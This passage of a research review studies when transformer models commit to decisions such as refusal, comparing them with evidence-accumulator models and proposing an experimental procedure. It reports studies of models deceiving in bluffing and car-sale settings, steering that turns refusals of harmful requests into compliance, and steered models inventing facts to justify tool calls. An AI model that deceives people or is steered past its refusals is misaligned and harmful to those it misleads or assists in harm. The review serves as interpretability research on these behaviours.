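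The log-odds track the answer the model will output, whether or not that answer is correct. In the comparison task, the model's preference stabilised on a wrong answer in eight runs, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens.

### Why rerunning a greedy reply proves nothing

In these experiments, the model always wrote the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding. A tempting test of commitment is to stop a greedy reply halfway, let the model continue from there, and see whether it gives the same answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that it always will. If x is the prompt and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the reply, each token satisfies

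$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_v \Pr\left(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_t\right)$$

Restarting after token t gives the model the same input as before, so it generates the same $r_{t+1}$. The next input is then the same too, and so on for each token until the end of the reply.

The test therefore gives the original answer from every starting point, including the end of the prompt. It would place every decision before the first generated token, however much the reply depended on working out the sums. The earlier point about determinism in layers applies to text too. The log-odds avoid the problem because they also measure how close the model is to the answer it doesn't give, and random sampling does so because the new text can differ from the original.

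### What the stabilisation time leaves open

The stabilisation time can only be identified after a run, because it depends on the eventual answer and on δ not changing sign again. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that uses only the text so far: stop when δ is at least 2 in either direction and has kept the same sign for three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, the answer that δ favoured at that point matched the model's eventual answer in only 51% or 52% of runs, which is about chance. The sign of δ changed between two and seven times per run on average.

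Rules tuned to each task did much better. In the stricter replication, they predicted 90% to 100% of answers in runs not used for tuning, but three of the four rules did so only once the reply was at least 65% complete.

Steering moved the log-odds but almost never changed the preferred answer. The most effective edit, at layer 24, moved δ in the intended direction in 68% of states, but the average shift was 0.115, and the states were on average 2.58 away from the point where the preference reverses. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of states, and a small test with full replies produced no changed answers. Because the average shift covered less than a twentieth of the distance, these results can't show that the answer was committed; a larger edit might have reversed it. A test of commitment would also need to compare the same edit before and after the stabilisation time.

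The study therefore measures legibility, with the model's own probabilities as the reader.

### Sampling from one sentence after another

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) applied sentence-by-sentence sampling to deception instead of refusal, on a much larger scale. They built five settings in which a model can gain by misleading someone, such as a card game that rewards bluffing and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. They never ask the model to deceive. Software compares what the model does with the true state of the game or sale, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of the text.

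The method has four steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same situation and keep one honest and one deceptive reply.
2. Cut the reasoning after a sentence and sample 50 continuations from that point.
3. Record the share $\hat{p}(k)$ of continuations from sentence k that end in deception.
4. Search for the sentences where this share changes most, first by repeatedly halving the text and then by testing more points around the largest change.

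A sentence counts as a commitment juncture if it changes the share by more than 0.3:

$$\left|\hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)\right| > 0.3$$

With 50 continuations, each share has a standard error of at most 0.07, and the difference between two shares has a standard error of at most 0.1. A change of 0.3 is therefore at least three standard errors. Merrill and Srivastava tested about 14 sentences in each chain of thought, so chance would produce a false jump towards deception in at most roughly 2% of chains.

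They analysed 100,000 chains of thought from four models, using more than 94 million sampled continuations. The jumps were much more common than chance would predict:

| Model | Deceptive replies with a jump towards deception | Honest replies with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
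| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 71.0% |

On average, the first jump came between 52% and 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the outcome. This is much later than the opening sentences that settled some refusals, but the two studies used different choices and selected their prompts differently.

The low share of gpt-oss-20b's deceptive replies with a jump may mean that the model drifts gradually into deception, but it could also result from the starting value of p. A deceptive reply ends with p at 1, and an honest reply ends with p at 0. If p starts at 0.8, it cannot jump by 0.3 on the way to 1 unless it falls first, whereas it must fall by 0.8 to reach 0. The high share of honest replies with a jump, 71%, fits this second explanation.

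Because the experimenters selected replies that ended in deception, the probability of deception must rise during any reply that starts with some chance of honesty. The readiness potential, a buildup of brain activity before voluntary movement, appears in averages for a similar reason. The more informative finding is that one sentence often accounts for much of the rise.

A sentence that raises the chance of deception from 0.2 to 0.55 counts as a juncture but not as commitment in the sense used here, because 45% of the continuations from it would still be honest. A commitment point in the same data would be the sentence after which the share of deceptive continuations stays close to 0 or 1.

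Merrill and Srivastava checked whether people could recognise the junctures. Five online workers read each of 100 excerpts from deceptive replies, once without the critical sentence and once with it. The majority predicted deception for 26.1% of the excerpts that stopped before the sentence and 78.7% of those that included it. In another test, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. They saw no clear decision in about a third of responses, but when the majority picked a sentence, the automatic method had chosen the same one 96.8% of the time.

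The experimenters also steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 50 tokens from points just before a juncture. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, so steering could still change the outcome at those points. They did not repeat the steering just after the juncture, which would have shown whether it stops working there. The labels are also imperfect because, in a setting where the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it was a mistake.

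### Choices that a probe can predict before any reasoning

Some choices change direction during the reasoning, as the sampling experiments show, but many others are predictable before it begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied whether a reasoning model will call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained linear probes to predict this choice from the model's internal state just before the first token of reasoning. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of test questions.

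The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end in more than 80% of cases. In the remaining cases, the early prediction was usually wrong, so the reasoning, or the random sampling within it, may have changed the choice.

Much of the early success could come from the prompt. Some questions came with no tools, and others came with tools that plainly didn't fit the request. Comparison with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt, like the ones Kazei trained, would show how much the internal state adds.

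Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained similar probes on five chat models that write out their reasoning when asked. The models answered two-option questions of four kinds:

| Question | AUROC of the probe before any reasoning |
|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is some behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
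| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes were weakest on the logic questions, where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of those correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. On anachronisms, reasoning barely changed its accuracy, from 87.4% to 87.8%. This pattern would be expected if a model works out hard answers in its written reasoning but has already computed easy ones by the end of the prompt.

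These probe results measure legibility rather than commitment, although Cox and colleagues call such answers "pre-committed". Neither study concerns refusal.

### Whether the reasoning decides, confirms or rationalises

Even when an answer is predictable before the reasoning, the reasoning might determine it, only confirm it, or rationalize it. Cox and colleagues tested this by taking replies in which the model had answered correctly and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and question type, at most 20% of answers changed. Most of these answers didn't depend on the written reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning only confirmed them.

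They then replaced the reasoning with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of each model's answers. Those answers had been almost perfectly legible before the reasoning, and the models hardly needed the reasoning to find them, but they were not committed relative to a class of interventions that includes replacing the text. A model may normally confirm its first answer only because the reasoning it writes agrees with that answer.

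Steering experiments give the best evidence of rationalisation. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed the models towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the questions and whether the push was towards or away from a call. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

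On one set of questions, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 cases where it otherwise would not have. Two language models classified the steered model's reasoning in these cases and agreed on 58 of them. In 53 of those, the reasoning included facts or assumptions invented to support the call. In the other five, it included a reason not to make the call but dismissed it.

Cox and colleagues saw similar made-up claims when they steered answers. A model steered towards a wrong answer about basketball wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they steered every generated token, including the answer itself, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. The method rarely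 changed the answer of a reasoning model.

It would be a mistake to infer from these results that ordinary reasoning merely rationalises. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered at every generated token, so the push shaped the reasoning as the model wrote it. They found that the same steering was less effective when Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning:

| Questions and direction of steering | Choices reversed with reasoning | Choices reversed without reasoning |
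|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards a tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from a tool | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, towards a tool | 53% | 27% |

If the reasoning only justified a choice the model had already made, removing it should make little difference. The invented facts probably help produce the tool call, because later tokens can attend to them. Alternatively, a longer reply may give the steering more tokens to act on.

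In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text on refusal from the effect of the internal states. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses and steered the model away from refusing. When its original reasoning was held fixed, steering turned at most 43% of the refusals into compliance. When the model wrote new reasoning under the same kind of steering, 94% became compliance. Reusing that new reasoning without steering still produced compliance in 48% of cases. Lists of typical refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, so they used a safety classifier, which agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

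The causal window in these figures covers both the text and the internal states. The original reasoning helped keep the refusal in place, and new reasoning alone produced about half of the steering's effect. Kompella and Mahajan found that steering Sarvam-30B at every token restored many refusals, and this effect may also work through the generated text.

Reasoning can also make a model less likely to refuse. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, it refused more often. Their prompts included many that the model would otherwise have answered, while Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused. In both experiments, the written reasoning partly determined whether the model refused, and the content of that reasoning determined whether it made refusal more or less likely.

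## How far a transformer resembles an evidence accumulator

The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence accumulates, that noise enters along the way, that deliberation can last as long as needed, and that it ends when the evidence reaches a bound, after which new evidence has no effect. A transformer computes both through its layers and along the text, and an assumption that fails in one direction may hold in the other.

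### Adding up through the layers

The residual stream looks like accumulated evidence because every layer adds to a running total. The two kinds of sum differ in where the additions come from:

$$\text{accumulator: } x_{t+1} = x_t + e_t \qquad\qquad \text{transformer: } h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_{l+1}\left(H^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is a new noisy sample of the stimulus, and $f$ is a layer's computation on the states at all positions. The accumulator's samples come from outside and don't depend on the total so far. In a transformer, all the evidence is in the prompt before the first layer runs, and each layer computes its addition from the states the earlier layers produced. If ten layers each raise the refusal margin by 1, all ten may be responding to the word "kill". The total in a drift-diffusion model translates into log-odds only because its samples are independent, and the layers' additions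 aren't guaranteed to be.

A forward pass also has no noise, so nothing across its layers corresponds to the variation in choices and response times that accumulator models predict when someone sees the same stimulus repeatedly.

A transformer also has a fixed amount of time, since every prompt passes through the same number of layers. An accumulator reaches its bound sooner when the evidence is strong, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal mostly did not find that a model's preference settles at an earlier layer when questions are easier. Qwen3-4B answered 86% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly and only 41% of another, yet its answers improved most sharply at layer 25 on both. Neither fine-tuning nor changing the number of options moved that layer. In two other models, the sharpest improvement did come later on the hardest set, by five layers in Llama-3.1-8B and one in Granite.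 These are averages over 100 questions, so they could hide differences between individual questions.

The abrupt change may have more to do with choosing a letter than with deciding in general. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B responded to multiple-choice and open-ended questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The study used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Multiple-choice answers appeared abruptly at middle depth, while refusals of open-ended questions built up gradually, at least when averaged over prompts.

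### Layers and human response times

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) compared 18 language models and two vision models with people on individual questions. The tasks included naming capital cities, classifying animals and judging logical arguments. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, people asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield.

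They used the logit lens to compute the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one at each layer. The "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. The "change of mind" score is the model's strongest preference for the wrong answer at any layer, minus any preference for it that remains at the end. If the log-odds go from −1 to −3 and end at +2, the score is 3. If they end at −1, the score is 2, because the model still favours the wrong answer by 1.

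Models generally began to favour the correct answer in later layers when there was a tempting alternative. On the capitals task, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout. Measures of how the preference developed across layers also improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times over those based on the model's final output alone. Larger models did not always predict people's behaviour better.

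These results show that some questions are hard for both people and models, but they don't show that both answer by accumulating evidence. Many of the individual correlations were close to zero. The changes of mind also differ from those in Resulaj and colleagues' experiment, where people reversed a choice because their brains were still processing the last of the evidence when they made it. A forward pass receives no late evidence, so a reversal must come from further processing of the same prompt. Hu and colleagues did not study refusal, and nobody has compared the layer at which a refusal settles with the time people take to decide on the same request.

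### Late evidence in small models

Once an accumulator reaches its bound, contrary evidence should also stop having an effect. Jacopin tested something close to this in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. He calls it "prolepsis" when a model commits early, particular attention heads carry the choice forward, and no later layer corrects it.

The experiment started from the rhyme edit described earlier, which made the word "around" likely. That edit acted at layers 22 to 25. Jacopin then added a feature for a competing word, "back", at layers 23 to 25 only, at up to twice the strength of the first edit. The last column, calculated from his probabilities, gives the log-odds of "back" over "around":

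| Strength of the competing edit | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 0.0000000008 | −20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.0000000098 | −17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 0.00000012 | −15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | 0.0000013 | −12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 0.000014 | −10.5 |

The log-odds of "back" over "around" suggest that the commitment is not irrevocable. Jacopin concludes that it is, because "back" remained very unlikely and "around" became slightly more likely. But an absorbing bound would have kept the log-odds at −20.2, whereas they rose by about 2.4 for every 5 units of strength and covered nearly half the distance to zero. If that trend continued, "back" would become more likely than "around" at a strength of about 42, roughly four times that of the original edit. The late layers were still sensitive to the new evidence, and "back" remained less likely because its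 log-odds started so low.

Jacopin also points out that an attention head at layer 21, which helps carry the rhyme, did not respond to the competing edit, but it couldn't have, because the edit entered at layer 23 and later layers can't affect earlier ones within a forward pass. In another of his tests, Gemma rhymed 2 of 10 couplets normally and 8 of 10 when he skipped the last two layers, which suggests that late layers sometimes override a rhyme. Ten couplets is a small sample, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that no later layer interferes.

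Jacopin's other evidence comes from factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B. Replacing the internal states at the words that name a subject changed 22.5% of answers when done in the first four layers, and none of 596 when done in the last four. This shows that the model no longer uses those positions in the last four layers, perhaps because attention may already have copied the fact elsewhere. He acknowledges that he can't rule out a generic explanation, in which a residual stream tends to preserve whatever already dominates it. Neither task involved refusal.

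### Counting letters along the text

The analogy has a better chance with text, which can bring in new evidence at every step. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, adapted the kind of task that neuroscientists use. A model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and must say at the end which of two target letters appeared more often. The standard condition had 40 letters in random order, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The experimenters filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last. After the last letter, the model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first.

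A simple accumulator solves this task perfectly by adding 1 for one target and subtracting 1 for the other. Every letter then has equal weight. To find the weights that seven models actually used, Xue and colleagues fitted

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the difference between the model's final scores for the two targets on trial t, and $x_{ti}$ is +1 or −1 depending on which target appeared at position i, or 0 for any other letter. The weights $w_i$ are the evidence kernel. Experiments on animals have to infer a kernel from choices, but a language model provides a graded score on every trial. The fit was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep the estimates stable.

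The direct answers depended far too much on the last few letters. The first letter had a small extra influence, and most of the letters in between had little. The models assigned the correct answer about the same probability as an even guess would, and often slightly less.

Longer sequences made the direct answers worse, the opposite of what we would expect from a noisy accumulator. The more common letter's lead grew from 2 in sequences of 20 to 6 in sequences of 60. If every letter added independent noise, the total noise would grow only with the square root of the length, so the signal-to-noise ratio should have risen by a factor of 3/√3, or about 1.7.

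A leaky accumulator produces a kernel that rises towards the end, but other mechanisms can too. When the models answered, their attention to the letters was also strongest at the last letter, with a weaker peak at the first, so they may have been reading a few recent letters rather than a running total that had faded. Xue and colleagues did not test whether the internal states contained such a total.

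With written reasoning, the weights became nearly uniform and the answers improved, even though attention from the final answer to the original letters still favoured the two ends. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the model went through the letters again, wrote down counts, and attended to those counts when it answered. They think the reasoning builds a total that the direct answers lacked, but these examples can't show how often that happens or whether the written counts cause the improvement.

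The models accumulated evidence without a bound. If they had stopped counting once one letter was far enough ahead, late letters would have had less weight. The length of the reasoning also depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the counts were, whereas the duration of a drift-diffusion process depends heavily on the strength of the evidence.

In another experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation, could answer before the last letter, and were told after each game whether they had been right. They became more confident but less accurate, and gave the last letter even more weight. The kernels covered only games in which the model saw all 20 letters, so they left out early answers, where a bound might show. The models were also fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters for each token, so larger ones may count better without reasoning.

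Other kinds of evidence also add up imperfectly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) modelled how examples in a prompt change a model's belief. The log-odds grew in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ for N examples, so each new example counted for less. With α = 0.5, going from 4 examples to 16 would double the evidence rather than quadruple it. Steering shifted the curve, so the model needed fewer or more examples to reach the same belief, much as changing the starting point would in an accumulator.

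### Noise, time and self-written evidence

Generation is also noisy, unlike a forward pass. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent models the same prompts with five random seeds. At a temperature of 1, 12% to 24% of prompts got both refusals and compliant answers, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% still did, partly because of hardware rounding and inconsistent judging.

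*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes how a language model's internal state changes from one sentence to the next, using a drift, a random term and sudden switches between regimes. The random term covers whatever the drift leaves out, including differences between sentences, so a good fit wouldn't show that the language model accumulates evidence.

A larger difference is that a reasoning model's current leaning affects the next sentence it writes, whereas an animal's leaning in the dot and click experiments has no effect on the next dot or click. This feedback alone can make early sentences matter more than later ones. Suppose the chance that the next sentence favours refusal equals the share of earlier sentences that did, starting from one imaginary sentence on each side. The n-th sentence then changes the expected final share by 1/(n + 2), which is a third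 for the first sentence and a twelfth for the tenth. Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that an opening sentence can settle a refusal can therefore be explained without a bound. A falling kernel is evidence of a bound only if the experimenter, rather than the model, chooses the evidence.

Reasoning can vary in length up to a limit, and it tends to be longer for harder problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that harder content-moderation dilemmas led to longer response times in people and longer reasoning in models. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), human response time and model reasoning length were still correlated after controlling for question length. Moderation is close to refusal, but judging someone else's content is a different task from deciding whether to answer a request. The letter-counting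 results also show that reasoning can get longer simply because there is more material to process.

The marker that closes the reasoning is the nearest thing to a bound in generated text. No one has tested whether a model closes its reasoning when its preference for refusing or complying reaches a consistent strength. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, a preference often reversed after passing a set threshold, so at least that threshold was not absorbing.

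### Cortex and language models on one scale

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint first posted in August 2026, compares brains and language models directly. It asks how much of the next internal state comes from outside input and how much from the system's own current state, the same distinction that Luo and colleagues drew between input-driven and autonomous movement in rats. The model is linear:

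$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the internal state and u is the input. The input-driven share is the fraction of the variance in the next state that u alone explains. The autonomous share is the additional fraction explained by also knowing the current state. For language models, each step is a token position at a fixed layer, and u summarises the token embeddings.

| System | Input-driven share | Autonomous share |
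|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Five language models | 0.48–0.56 | 0.26–0.33 |

The preprint therefore calls the cortex autonomous-dominated and the language models input-dominated. But the label depends on how many numbers describe the input. The main analysis used eight for the language models and two for the brains. With only two for the language models, the input-driven share in two of the models fell from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, and both became autonomous-dominated. Rat orbitofrontal cortex stayed autonomous-dominated with either number. The original difference remained when eight numbers were used for both models and brains, but eight numbers describing a rat's task don't carry the same information as eight describing a text. A transformer should also show some input dominance because the vector at each position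 starts from that position's own token.

The preprint also tested whether language models show a change like the one in rats at commitment. In Luo and colleagues' rat recordings, the autonomous activity became slightly more persistent after the estimated moment of commitment. The language models showed no significant such change around the answer token, but the estimates were too noisy to detect or exclude one as small as the rats'. The test covered only short answers to factual prompts, not refusals or long reasoning.

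In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks on a version of the rats' click task. Three designs were recurrent, carrying an internal state from one moment to the next, and three were feedforward, including a transformer. All six reached about the same accuracy. Persistence rose more at commitment in the recurrent networks as a group, though the two groups overlapped unless there was a delay between the clicks and the response. A transformer can therefore match an accumulator's choices without keeping a running total, because it can reread all the clicks at each step. For the same reason, accumulator-like refusals would not show that a language model contains an accumulator.

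### What experiments on refusal could test

| Prediction of accumulator models | Through the layers | Along the text | Tested on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trials can end differently | no counterpart | testable | yes, by repeated sampling |
| Each new piece of evidence has a measurable weight | no counterpart | testable | no |
| Close cases take longer | only as a later settling layer | testable from reasoning length | no |
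| Stopping early changes some choices | only by skipping layers | testable by cutting reasoning short | in part |
| Evidence has no effect after the bound | testable with edits | testable with inserted text | only with edits to internal states |

Yin and colleagues found that models refused more often when their reasoning was cut short. This is relevant to the fourth prediction, but it doesn't show that a bound normally ends the reasoning. Steering at different layers is relevant to the last prediction, although steering adds an artificial push rather than new evidence about the request.

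The largest gap is the lack of a measured kernel, which would show how much weight the model gives evidence at each position. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) comes closest to measuring one. Across eight models, adding an irrelevant harm-related word to a prompt that a model would otherwise answer raised the refusal rate by up to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that a model refused, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by up to 28 points. These figures give weights for particular words, but not for the same evidence at different positions.

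An experimenter could adapt the letter-counting task by revealing a request over several turns, with each turn adding a detail that makes it look slightly more or less harmful. Randomising the order and measuring the refusal margin at the end would give a kernel. However, the effects of the details might not add up. Unlike one letter in a count, a single plain statement of harmful intent may be enough for a refusal whatever else the request contains. The experimenter could check this by measuring the margin with each of two details alone and with both together. If one detail raises it by 2, the other by 3 and the pair by 5, their effects add up. If the pair raises it by only 3, a weighted sum is the wrong description, and the kernel would be hard to interpret.

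## A procedure for locating commitment in a transformer

The procedure below is a proposed test for commitment. Its parts come from the experiments described so far, none of which ran the whole test on refusal. Most of the controls are included to prevent problems that affected, or could have affected, an experiment without them.

| Step | Error it prevents | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the outcome and its margin | Counting broken text as a changed answer | A separate label for incoherent or unfinished replies |
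| 2. Choose borderline harmless prompts in matched pairs | Mistaking a ceiling for commitment | A second outcome that the same edit should change |
| 3. State the perturbation class and tolerance | Choosing the edits after seeing the results | Repeated runs without an edit |
| 4. Plot legibility by layer | Mistaking a topic or a word for a decision | Test prompts on topics kept out of training |
| 5. Sweep edits by layer and position | Mistaking general damage, or the movement of information, for a decision | Random directions of matched size, patches in both directions, and all-position against last-position patches |
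| 6. Introduce contrary evidence at successive points | Assuming that a stable preference would resist new evidence | Neutral evidence of the same length |
| 7. Sample forward from fixed states | Selecting on outcomes | Separate samples for finding a moment and for testing it |
| 8. Report an interval | Treating a few observed flips as proof of a low flip rate | A repeat on new families of prompts |

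### The outcome and its margin

The experiment should use both a judgement of the whole reply and a continuous measure, the refusal margin. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends several measures for each experiment, because a yes-or-no outcome hides any change too small to flip it. It also warns against tracking the log-probability of only one answer, since an edit may raise the log-probabilities of both. The refusal margin avoids that problem because it is a difference, so equal rises cancel out.

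The formula for the margin can affect the result. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which studies why models answer questions when they should admit ignorance, compares a model's strongest immediate tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. Foo and Lee instead sum over a list of openers on each side. Suppose ten refusal openers each have a logit of 1 and a single compliance opener has a logit of 3. Comparing the strongest tokens gives 1 − 3 = −2, which favours compliance, while summing gives 1 + log 10 − 3 = +0.30, which favours refusal. The experimenter should therefore choose the formula and the word lists before making any edits, as Foo and Lee did with their lists.

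Each reply then gets one of four labels: refusal, answer, incoherent or unfinished. The unfinished label matters for reasoning models. When Kompella and Mahajan edited a few attention heads in Sarvam-30B, the model refused no more often than before, but most replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Those replies are missing data, so they provide little evidence about whether the edit could have changed the outcome.

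### Borderline pairs

The test needs prompts that the model refuses about half the time. If the model refuses a prompt every time by a wide margin, an edit can have a real effect without changing the outcome, which can be mistaken for commitment.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes this mistake and others from the research behind *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Patches between matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B had erratic effects on refusal, positive for some requests and negative for others. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the more harmful requests, so the measure had little room to change. The same patches changed the model's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the patching worked. Measuring a second outcome in this way is a useful control whenever an edit seems to do nothing.

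An experiment on gpt-oss-20b had the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with text that presented a harmful request as acceptable, and none of seven refusals changed. No changes in seven trials is compatible with a true rate of change as high as about 43%, so the result could not establish that the decision was irreversible. In a later test with a series of arguments from weak to strong, 6 of 10 refusals changed, and 5 of 10 changed when he repeated the test.

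Borderline prompts can be hard to find. In the gpt-oss test, the model tended to refuse or answer each item consistently, and only 5.6% of items had a refusal rate in the middle range. When borderline prompts are scarce, an experimenter can vary the strength of the intervention instead of the prompt, and record the margin as well as the outcome.

Harmless prompts are enough, and they avoid eliciting dangerous text. A pair might be "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question with "stop" in place of "kill", if the model tends to refuse one and answer the other. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The experimenter can then take internal states that arise naturally on one prompt and patch them into the model's run on the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies,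 reserves setting a component to zero for cases without such a pair, because zeros put the network in a state it would not normally reach.

A prompt that produced five refusals in ten samples may have a true refusal rate of 30% or 70%, so the experimenter should select prompts with one set of samples and measure their starting refusal rates with another. The result will apply only to borderline requests. Outcomes near a margin of zero are easier to reverse, so a model may well commit earlier on requests that are plainly harmful or innocent.

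### The perturbation class and the tolerance

Before the sweep, the experimenter writes down which edits count, specifying the component or direction, the layers and positions, the largest permitted size, and how long the edit lasts. For example, an edit might "replace the part of the state along the harm direction with its value in the twin prompt, at one layer and all prompt positions, while the model processes the prompt". An edit that continues through generation, as in Kompella and Mahajan's steering experiments, can also affect the outcome through the text the model writes, so it can't isolate commitment within a single pass.

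The permitted size should follow the typical distance between twin prompts at each layer, so that the edit doesn't become relatively weaker with depth.

It makes sense to define a narrow class of edits and a wider one. The narrow class might contain only edits along the harm direction, and the wider one might add changes to late attention and persona directions, as well as joint edits at several layers. The gap between the commitment points found with each class shows how much the measured point depends on the choice of edits.

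The tolerance ε has to be higher than the rate at which outcomes change without any edit. Nguyen and colleagues ran one model twice on harmless prompts, and 7% of the outcomes changed. With a tolerance of 5%, that model would count as uncommitted at every layer, even under an edit that did nothing. Running each prompt twice without an edit measures this rate.

### Legibility on new topics

The next step is to plot the accuracy of a probe and the margin from the logit lens at every layer. The test prompts should cover topics that were absent from the probe's training data. Foo and Lee kept four categories of harm, including fraud and cyberattacks, out of the data they used to compute their directions, and tested on those. Merrill and Srivastava's results show why this matters. They tried to predict the sentences at which a model turns towards deception, training on four settings and testing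 on a fifth. Predictors based on words transferred poorly, while predictors based on changes in attention did better.

Before concluding that a refusal can't yet be read at some layer, the experimenter should also check that the same method can read something known to be present there. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far various directions in OLMo-3-7B lay within a set of moral directions, at the last token before the reply. Directions that were moral by construction scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.56), so a low score for the refusal direction there couldn't show that it lacked moral content.

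These curves help to choose where to intervene, but they don't enter the estimate of the commitment point.

### Sweeping layers and positions

For each edit π and layer l, the experimenter counts how often the outcome changes across n pairs:

$$\hat f_\pi(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[Y_i^{\pi,l}\neq Y_i\right]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome of the unedited run, $Y_i^{\pi,l}$ is the outcome with the edit, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the two outcomes differ and 0 otherwise.

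Two preliminary runs check the code. In the first, Foo and Lee intercepted each state and returned it unchanged, which should never alter the output. The second copies the twin's states at every position in a layer, which should reproduce the twin's output whichever layer is used. If it doesn't, the code has an error. Repeating the patch at the last position alone then shows by which layer the relevant information has reached that position.

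The patches should run in both directions, from the refused prompt to the answered one and the reverse. Zhang and Nanda tested only one direction in their comparison of patching methods and left the other to later work. The two directions can give different results for refusal, because a model may be easier to push into refusing than out of it.

Steering along random directions of the same size is an essential control when prompts are borderline. In an early experiment, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction seemed to reverse 23% of its replies. When Reblitz-Richardson later ran a controlled version with 20 random directions, the harm direction reversed no replies at either of two sizes, although it shifted every margin the same way, by 2.1 or 2.6 on average. The random directions instead pushed margins towards zero, which flipped many replies with small margins. Their flip rates at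 the 95th percentile were 61% and 83%. Counting only flips would have made the random directions look more important than the harm direction, so the experimenter should also record which way each margin moved.

Foo and Lee also used a stricter control, a direction computed in the usual way from two sets of harmless prompts, so that it contains no contrast in harm. To test whether they could undo an ablation, they removed the direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, then added back only each prompt's original component along it. This restored 95% of the lost margin, while doing the same with a random direction restored none, so the ablation had worked by removing that direction and not by damaging the network in general.

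It is best to start the sweep at the last layer and work backwards, because this can save computation. Commitment at a layer requires every later edit to fail too, so one edit that clearly exceeds the tolerance rules out commitment at its own layer and all earlier ones. Repeatedly halving the range, as Merrill and Srivastava did with sentences, is riskier here because an edit's effect may vanish in the middle layers and return near the output.

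### Contrary evidence at successive points

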